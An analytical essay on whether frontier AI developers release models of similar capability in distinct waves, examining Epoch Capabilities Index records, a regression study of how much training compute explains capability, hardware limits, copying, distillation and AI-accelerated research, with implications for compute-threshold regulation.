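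OpenAI's first reasoning models scored about 136 that September, but by the end of the year other developers had released models at closely spaced scores just below that, with an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.7, DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 135.2.

Since then the record has risen in small steps. Eleven models broke it between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one every seven weeks on average, and none raised it by more than 3.2 points. All record holders' scores since September 2024 lie within about two points of a straight line. Epoch extended that line beyond its data, which gave a score between 165.3 and 165.8 for the first half of September 2026, and Astra scored 166.

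OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records since September 2024, so the smooth line mostly tracks one company's releases. This makes it limited evidence for the wave claim, which is about several companies.

Across all developers, release dates cluster somewhat. Between 5 and 19 February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all released major models, two of them on the same day. The number of developers releasing at least one model on the list each month from January to July was 1, 7, 4, 10, 4, 6 and 8. Randomly distributing the same total over seven months would give counts at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the clustering could be due to chance.

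Even when release dates cluster, the scores of successive clusters overlap. The four February models scored between 152.1 and 156.2, and GPT-5.2 Pro, from the previous December, beat three of them. Among all the listed models above 150, the only gap of more than one point is between 158.9 and 161.1. OpenAI released the models on both sides of it, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. This is limited evidence against waves, since small models can fill a gap between flagships and measurement error would blur a narrow one. But waves that appear only when the models filling the gaps are excluded would be of little use to a regulator.

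The strict version of steady progress also fails, because most developers are not near the line. As of August 2026, the best models from Google, xAI, Meta and the three Chinese companies had been five to eight months behind the line when they were released. The line may also be straight partly because of how Epoch constructs the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a ten-point difference doesn't necessarily represent the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale.

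The list best fits a frontier that two or three companies advance in frequent small steps while the rest follow some months behind. This leaves Hashim's proposal without an obvious moment when one generation is complete and the next has not started.

### Different strengths behind similar scores

Two models can have the same ECI and be good at different things. Epoch also scores mathematics and software engineering separately. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better in software engineering than their general score would predict, and that their weakness in mathematics might be shrinking.

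Single benchmarks can show much larger differences. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its ECI was about four points above GPT-5.5's. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported 65.5% for Fable 5 and 40.8% for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. Fable 5 also led on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, solving 88% of the problems against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI regained the lead on that tier three months later, when its Astra model scored 98%.

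The November 2026 models follow the same pattern. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that these two models have the highest ECI scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but found it poor at software engineering.

A regulator would test for specific dangers, so a harmless result for one model is weaker evidence about a rival with the same general score if the rival is much better at the relevant task.

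### What developers have before they release it

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing its skill at hacking. In a June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

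The ECI list omits Mythos Preview, so it may understate how capable Anthropic's models were that April. Anthropic's best listed model at the time was Claude Opus 4.7 at 155.9, nearly six points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which would put Anthropic about five months behind OpenAI. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, and it scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview was nearly as capable, Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI in April or ahead of it.

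Even a public release may not show everything a model can do. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 has the same base model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with safety filters. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system passed requests flagged as unsafe to weaker Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output. The effect on a general score is probably small, but it would be larger on tests of hacking or biology, the areas the filters are meant to cover.

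OpenAI's dates need the same caution. Epoch's records of open and closed models give 20 December 2024 as o3's publication date and 16 April 2025 as its release date. The April version scored 147.1, a level the trend line reached only in late May. If the December version was equally capable, OpenAI was about five months ahead of the line when it announced o3. The two versions may have differed, so five months is an upper estimate. OpenAI was clearly using Astra before the public could, because its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

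Such delays can make developers look closer in capability than they are if the leader holds back its best model while rivals catch up with its public one. They can also make developers look further apart, as in the ECI list for Anthropic in April 2026. A regulator that relied on release dates could be wrong about which developer was ahead, and would start testing some models months after their developers had begun to use them.

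## How much of the capability difference compute explains

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher than Grok 3, though Epoch estimates that it used less than a tenth of the training compute. A few such pairs can't show how much compute usually matters. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated this from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. The "secret sauce" is whatever a company does better than its rivals at equal compute.

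Most of the 809 models came from a leaderboard of open-weight models that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero. They calculated training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For 16 models, including leading closed ones, they used a website's estimates of N and D.

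### The regression

The equation they fitted is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score, C is its training compute and a is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for a score of 90%. Log-odds suit test scores because scores are capped at 100%, and the same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near that cap.

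The slope, b, is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute, with period and developer held fixed. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at 0.79. For a model that scores 50%, tenfold compute therefore gives:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.79)) ≈ 0.69

The period term measures progress across the whole field by comparing models from two later periods, starting in October 2023 and July 2024, with those from the year before October 2023. The developer term measures how much better or worse a developer's models score than those of small developers, given the same compute and period. Ten major developers each have their own term, while the others are grouped by size and each group shares a term. The residual is the rest, including the effects of special-purpose training, luck and data errors.

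Any of these effects can be converted into a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would have raised the score by as much:

factor = 10^(effect / b)

Models from the last period score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first, at equal compute and from the same developer. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

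### Shares of the variation

Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in log-odds across all 809 models. These factors overlap because some companies both train large models and train them well, so the share attributed to each factor depends on the order in which they enter the regression. A Shapley decomposition averages what each factor adds over every possible order.

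Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, developer alone explained 25%, and the two together explained 50%. Compute would add 40 points if it entered first and 25 if it entered second, so its share would be the average, 32.5%. Developer would add 25 points if it entered first and 10 if it entered second, for a share of 17.5%.

By this method, compute explains 32% of the variation across all models and 45% among the 122 models from the ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. The residual accounts for 32% to 47%, and in the full sample it is larger than compute's share.

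Part of that residual comes from leaderboard entries that are further-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, with 770 entries sharing just 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally gave each version the compute of its base, so compute can't explain why two versions of the same base score differently.

### Developer factors

These are the estimated effects for the major developers, relative to small developers. All the factors except those for Nvidia, Microsoft and DeepSeek come from applying the formula above to the published effects.

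| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Developers clearly differ in efficiency, but the table's estimates are imprecise for the companies the wave claim is about. None of the effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is statistically distinguishable from zero. A conventional 95% interval for OpenAI's factor runs from about 0.2 to more than 500, so OpenAI could be much less efficient than a small developer or vastly more efficient.

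Nvidia and Microsoft rank at the top largely because of their small models. Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic data, much of it written by stronger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model, then training the smaller version on the original's outputs. Both are forms of distillation, so their compute figures leave out the compute used for the stronger models. In the study, the compute of the smallest model scoring at least 15% fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, with Minitron 4B at the low end. With small developers included, the fall was 8,000-fold.

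The ranking changes when Mertens and colleagues keep only the 61 larger models from major developers. Nvidia is then the regression's baseline, and the other nine companies all score far above it at equal compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI come out within a factor of three of one another, while OpenAI's factor is about 31 times Meta's. That would fit a wave claim restricted to a few leaders, but the compute figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the least reliable in the data.

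Extra compute also raises scores less in this group. The slope is 0.47 instead of 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to about 61%.

### Unequal models from equal compute

Models from the same developer differ too. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times as much. At equal compute, if the less efficient model scores 50%, the more efficient one scores:

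1 / (1 + e^(−0.789 × log10(41))) ≈ 0.78

The 41-fold figure is probably too high for flagship models because it is also based on small and specialized models, and because errors in compute estimates look like differences in efficiency. But even a much smaller difference would matter to a regulator who tests one model and exempts others trained with the same compute.

Mertens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that compute dominates at the frontier. The two findings are compatible because compute varies so much more than efficiency across the whole data set, though not within a wave. All the rows below use the slope of 0.79:

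| Difference | Factor | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 5th to 95th percentile of all models | 1,321 | 92% |
| Efficiency, 10th to 90th percentile of major developers' models | 41 | 78% |
| Shared progress, first to last period | 7.5 | 67% |
| Compute, lowest to highest of Hashim's four models | 2.4 | 57% |

How much of the capability difference compute explains depends on how widely compute varies among the models being compared. Compute alone is enough to predict that a very large model will outperform a very small one. It isn't enough to predict whether GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 is more capable, because their compute differs too little to outweigh ordinary differences in efficiency. If all the models in a wave had exactly the same compute, it would explain none of the differences between them, even though more compute would still improve every model.

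### The 80% to 90% figure

Mertens and colleagues base their frontier result on the best-scoring models at the beginning and end of the data. They attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They summarize this as 80% to 90%. In contrast, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability in the December 2026 article.

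These percentages depend on the baseline from which compute is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the baseline is about 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Meta used for Llama 2 70B. With a baseline of 10^24 FLOP, the same coefficients attribute 73% of GPT-4.5's performance to compute. No frontier developer is deciding between 10^18 and 10^26 FLOP, so the 88% figure is of little use for predicting how two rival flagship models will compare.

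The change from one model to the other doesn't depend on a starting point. GPT-4.5's score is 2.5 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's, and the regression divides that up as follows:

- more compute: +2.9
- shared progress: +0.7
- the change of developer from Meta to OpenAI: +0.3
- effects specific to the two models: −1.3

The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding. On this account, compute explains more than the entire rise, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Both conclusions depend on the study's estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B.

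### Checking the 5,000-fold increase

Meta's figure is not in doubt. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-4.5. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, far above what others have estimated:

| Basis of the GPT-4.5 estimate | FLOP | Multiple of Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
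| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10^27 | about 5,000 |
| Epoch AI, from test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 76 |
| Epoch AI's range for chips and training time | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 | 150 to 670 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 250 |

The third row starts from Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending, which estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The FLOP range assumes 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers. At that rate, even 100,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The last row relies on *GPT-4.5*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter. It relays estimates that the model has about five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data, and warns that the error bars are large.

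The study's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute probably went wrong because of its source for closed models, the *Models Table* on the website LifeArchitect.ai. The table lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters. According to its data dictionary, this figure includes all of a model's parameters, but the 6 × N × D rule should count only those used on each token. Even with all 4.5 trillion, reaching 4 × 10^27 FLOP would take nearly 150 trillion tokens, more than nine times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

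If we use Epoch's range for chips and training time and keep the slope unchanged, compute still accounts for most of the improvement, at 1.7 to 2.2 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds (67% to 88%). But GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may not be real, because an overestimate of its compute would produce the same result.

### The check without estimated models

Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models. DeepSeek-V3 then replaces GPT-4.5 as the best model in the last period, with a score of 73.2%. Compute is again the largest contributor.

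This check has a similar problem. The study gives DeepSeek-V3 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^25. DeepSeek (2024) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives:

With the parameters in use: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With all parameters: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

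The study's figure matches the second line, which is 18 times too high. DeepSeek-V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, not 75 times. The rise from 30.2% to 73.2% is 1.8 in log-odds (the study's table prints 2.5, apparently by mistake). At a slope of 0.79, four times the compute accounts for about 0.5 of that, or roughly a quarter. Better methods and data would have to explain most of the rest.

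The same error helps explain why DeepSeek ranks last in the table of developers, even though it trained a model comparable to GPT-4o for $5.6 million in chip rental. DeepSeek's true factor is probably well above 2.3, but how far above depends on how many of its other models in the data use only some of their parameters.

These corrections adjust one or two models by hand without rerunning the regression. If the study overstates compute mainly for the strongest models, it also understates the slope, and a corrected slope would attribute more of the capability difference to compute than the hand corrections do. So the corrections don't establish that efficiency matters more than compute. But they remove much of the support for the claim that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier, because one of the two comparisons behind that claim now contradicts it.

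### Knowledge tests and reasoning models

MMLU-Pro may overstate the role of compute, because it tests academic knowledge and larger models can store more facts. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute still contributed most at the frontier, but methods mattered more than they had on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. MMLU-Pro is also dated, since GPT-4.5 had already reached 84.6% by early 2025. Neither benchmark measures skill at hacking or long software projects.

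A larger limitation is that the study leaves out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten, including OpenAI's o1, because their data didn't cover the compute such models use while answering. Adding the ten back left the Shapley shares unchanged but lowered the estimate of how much progress at the frontier depends on compute. The 6 × N × D figures also leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

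Reasoning models give much less support to the idea that compute explains capability differences. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the figure is rough and varies by benchmark. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training using the new techniques could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training without them.

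Epoch also notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. By the study's slope, tripling compute raises log-odds by less than 0.4, enough to move a score from 50% to 59%. Frontier scores rose much more than that between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Differences between model families

Two years before the MIT study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that developers turn compute into capability at different rates. Researchers usually derive scaling laws by training a series of models for the purpose. This paper instead used 77 existing models from 21 families (the three sizes of Llama 2 form one family), so it calls its scaling laws observational.

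They first reduced the models' scores on a range of benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability. One general measure explained nearly 80% of the variation. They then related capability to compute:

capability = slope of the family × log(compute) + constant of the family

Within a single family, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the general measure. Mertens and colleagues found 32% across all models, though the comparison is loose because a family has only a few members and they share most of their methods. The relationship did not hold across families, since their slopes and constants differed.

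Ruan and colleagues put different model families on one scale by estimating how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. They call this amount Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs, and dividing it by the compute the developer actually used gives a compute factor. Their equation is more flexible than the MIT one because each family has its own slope as well as its own constant. If slopes differ, no single factor can describe the relative efficiency of two developers, because one could be three times as efficient as the other at 10^24 FLOP and no better at 10^26.

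Ruan and colleagues also fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. Predictions based on training compute were significantly worse than those based on the models' other test scores, probably because the same amount of compute yields different levels of capability in different model families.

Some of the differences between model families come from identifiable choices about design and training data. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) recorded these choices for 92 open models, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and used them to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Even across this wide range of sizes, adding those details to model size and token count improved the predictions on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. For example, training data with 15% to 25% code gave the best balance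 between language and programming tasks.

### Compute as a ceiling

When setting a threshold, the best model at a given amount of compute matters more than the average one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the best model's performance using data from several thousand open-weight models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

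Scores vary widely below this ceiling, but the ceiling rises steadily with compute. To test whether it is stable over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of later models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of the expected share. The ceiling also held up fairly well for about 2,400 more models, released as late as March 2026. This supports compute thresholds more strongly than anything in the MIT study, because it suggests that a compute limit also limits some abilities for a year or so.

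In mathematics, however, the ceiling on scores kept rising, mainly for models trained with more compute. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Some of that increase reflects longer training, because models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute. On MMLU-Pro, the ceiling for models of this size reached only 52%.

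The 98% line also leaves out the top 2% of models. Zhang and colleagues chose it because unusual results are common and would distort an estimate of the true maximum. They warn that the real ceiling could be higher if an uncommon kind of model does consistently better at the same compute. A regulator looking for dangerous capabilities would be most interested in those models.

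## Why developers reach similar levels at similar times

Developers get very different results from the same compute, yet the leading companies' flagship models of late 2025 scored within about four points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One possible cause is limited hardware, which makes developers' training compute similar. Another is that developers copy rivals' methods or train on the outputs of rivals' models, which makes their capabilities similar but often lets the copier use much less compute.

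### Shared hardware

The chips on sale and the size of the clusters built from them limit every developer's largest training run. Nesov (2024), in *What o3 becomes by 2028*, estimates that before 2024 there was probably no training cluster larger than about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and four months is about 10.4 million seconds. At 40% utilization:

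C = 30,000 × 10^15 × (1.04 × 10^7) × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A company that wanted to match GPT-4 using similar methods needed roughly as much training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nesov thinks the leading models of 2023 and 2024 fell within a fairly narrow range of 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, at most five times GPT-4's compute.

Hardware can also explain why other developers took so long to match GPT-4. Nesov argues that a rival without a big enough cluster or experience training at that scale couldn't have matched GPT-4 immediately at any price. Meta eventually matched it with 16,000 H100s.

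The explanation works well for those two years, although 10^26 FLOP was never a hard limit. A developer willing to train for eight months could have used twice as much compute. Epoch AI separates the growth in training compute into faster chips (1.4-fold a year), more chips (1.7-fold) and longer training (1.5-fold). Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Companies that buy the same generation of chips have that part in common, but the rest depends on how many chips each can afford and how long it is willing to train.

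During 2024 several companies built clusters of about 100,000 H100s, which cost about $5 billion each. The same calculation gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for one of these clusters, and Nesov expected models trained with 2 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP to be widespread in 2025. Only some developers used the extra compute. Grok 3 was in that range, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far below it, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

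By 2026 the hardware limit was even further away. Nesov had calculated that a training system drawing one gigawatt of power could train a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than fifty times what Anthropic used for most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, but probably not as much as the hardware allowed. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that Mythos 5 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. After Anthropic's statement in December, Nesov was considering a lower figure, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for Fable 5.0, which has the same base model. Shared hardware makes developers' compute similar only while they are all close to the limit, so it gives no reason to expect lasting clusters.

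Memory limits the size of the models that companies can offer to customers. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and spreading a model across too many machines makes it slow. Nesov assumes that a model can occupy two racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, each with 14 terabytes of memory, half of it for parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a byte holds two:

2 racks × 7 × 10^12 bytes × 2 parameters per byte = 28 trillion parameters

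For the H100, Nesov's limit is 1.3 trillion. A jump that large could produce a new generation of models at about the same time, but only among companies that use the same chips. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic can use a cluster that Amazon built from 400,000 of its own Trainium 2 chips, so these companies' limits rise on different dates.

### Copied methods

Companies with much less hardware can still try to copy the leaders' methods. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho asks whether this is enough for a company with about a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. Many Chinese developers are in that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho counts a new method as closing the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more. If both companies adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, the gap is still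 tenfold.

Methods spread through published papers, gossip and researchers changing jobs. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a company will put more effort into a problem that a rival has already solved. Ho cites an example from outside language models, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. Academics who knew only the outlines of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Ho estimates that it used about half as much compute.

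The best example among language models is the spread of reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the 4 × 10^25 it estimates for o1. Ho also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

The speed of the copying is better established than the tenfold saving. Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative because Epoch assumed that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. Epoch also inferred GPT-4o's compute from test scores. The true saving could easily be fivefold or twentyfold.

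Reasoning was also unusually cheap to copy. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Dario Amodei as saying the field was at a "crossover point", where spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the new stage of training brought huge gains. He added that companies were quickly raising this spending toward hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. A rival with little money can copy a method that costs $1 million but not one that costs hundreds of millions, so the reasoning models of early 2025 are a poor guide to how quickly others could match an expensive advance.

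Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy finished methods. The leaders also gain ideas and people from other developers, because they can read the papers behind open models and pay higher salaries. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

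Copying can keep leading companies with similar budgets close together, even if it doesn't favor the poorer ones, as long as methods leak and copying is quick compared with the rate at which new methods appear. Each important invention still separates the companies until the others have copied it.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a rival's model without learning how the rival built it. Ho finds this the most convincing explanation of how companies short of compute might keep up, since it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

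Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The tests in the table are AIME and MATH, both competition mathematics, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
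| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. Distillation therefore saves a factor of hundreds or more in pretraining compute if judged by MATH alone, but only several-fold if judged by GPQA. For this reason, Ho looks for cases where a model did well across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation saved at most sixfold in that case. By this reasoning, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be short by a factor of two, even with a generous fivefold saving.

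Training on another model's outputs requires little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be at least 100 billion tokens.

Distillation can keep followers a steady distance behind the leaders, but it can't start until the leader's model is available, and a leader can stop it by restricting access. Followers still need their own reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills. The larger problem for a compute threshold is that a follower may come close to the leader's capability with a fraction of the leader's training compute, so models in the same capability wave can differ in compute as much as models from different generations.

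### The timing of releases

A company with a nearly finished model has a reason to release it soon after a rival's launch, before customers switch. This would make release dates cluster even if the companies had developed their models at different times.

The evidence for this is thin. Several companies released major models within two weeks in February 2026, but the number of releases per month that year varied no more than chance could produce. A reader commenting on Nesov's article about model size relays a report that OpenAI had declared a "code red" after Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and planned to launch GPT-6 about a month later. Even if the report is accurate, a month is too short to plan and train a frontier model, so competition could have changed the launch date but not much about the model. Such clusters may recur as long as companies compete for the same customers, but a regulator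 can't use them to determine when the models became dangerous.

### What pulls developers apart

Ho thinks total compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and budgets are very unequal. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Chinese companies face American export controls on chips, and Ho thinks their compute shortage is unlikely to ease much within two or three years. Unequal budgets can leave a few rich companies with similar capabilities, but they make a single wave that includes everyone less likely.

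Secrecy slows copying between developers. In remarks covered by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said he believed the company trained its models more efficiently than its peers, but admitted that it couldn't see their data. When the evaluation organization METR investigated Anthropic's research that autumn, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

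Some of this secrecy has since loosened. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in November, he acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But while rivals can see from a loss curve how far ahead a company is, they can't learn from it how the company got there.

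Companies also withhold whole models, so rivals cannot distill them. The charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 notes that the November model is well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, in general capability. OpenAI's curve also includes an unreleased model from November.

These private models may also widen the leaders' advantage by speeding up their owners' research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If two developers start level and one gains 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace of the frontier,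 while the other improves twice as fast, the faster one will be 14 points ahead after a year. That is about twice the spread among eight leading developers in August 2026.

There are reasons to expect less than that. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The estimate also relied on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Rivals also have AI researchers of their own. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward, so OpenAI may be accelerating as well. If the leaders speed up together, they could stay close to one another while pulling ahead of other developers.

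How much of the advantage comes from AI itself is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. The calculation uses a simple model:

research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the labor and research compute stays the same, progress is about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). If research compute also doubles, progress is twice as fast. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. A developer with more compute for experiments could pull ahead of its rivals without a larger training run, and a threshold on training compute would not detect it.

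## Why equal compute can give unequal capability

Extra experiments lead to better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer. Either difference can make one company's model more capable than another's, even when their training runs are the same size.

### Reinforcement learning on equal foundations

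In December 2026 Kaplan compared models that had come out of pretraining about equally good at predicting text. 机器之心 gives the figures, in which a lower loss is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
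| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

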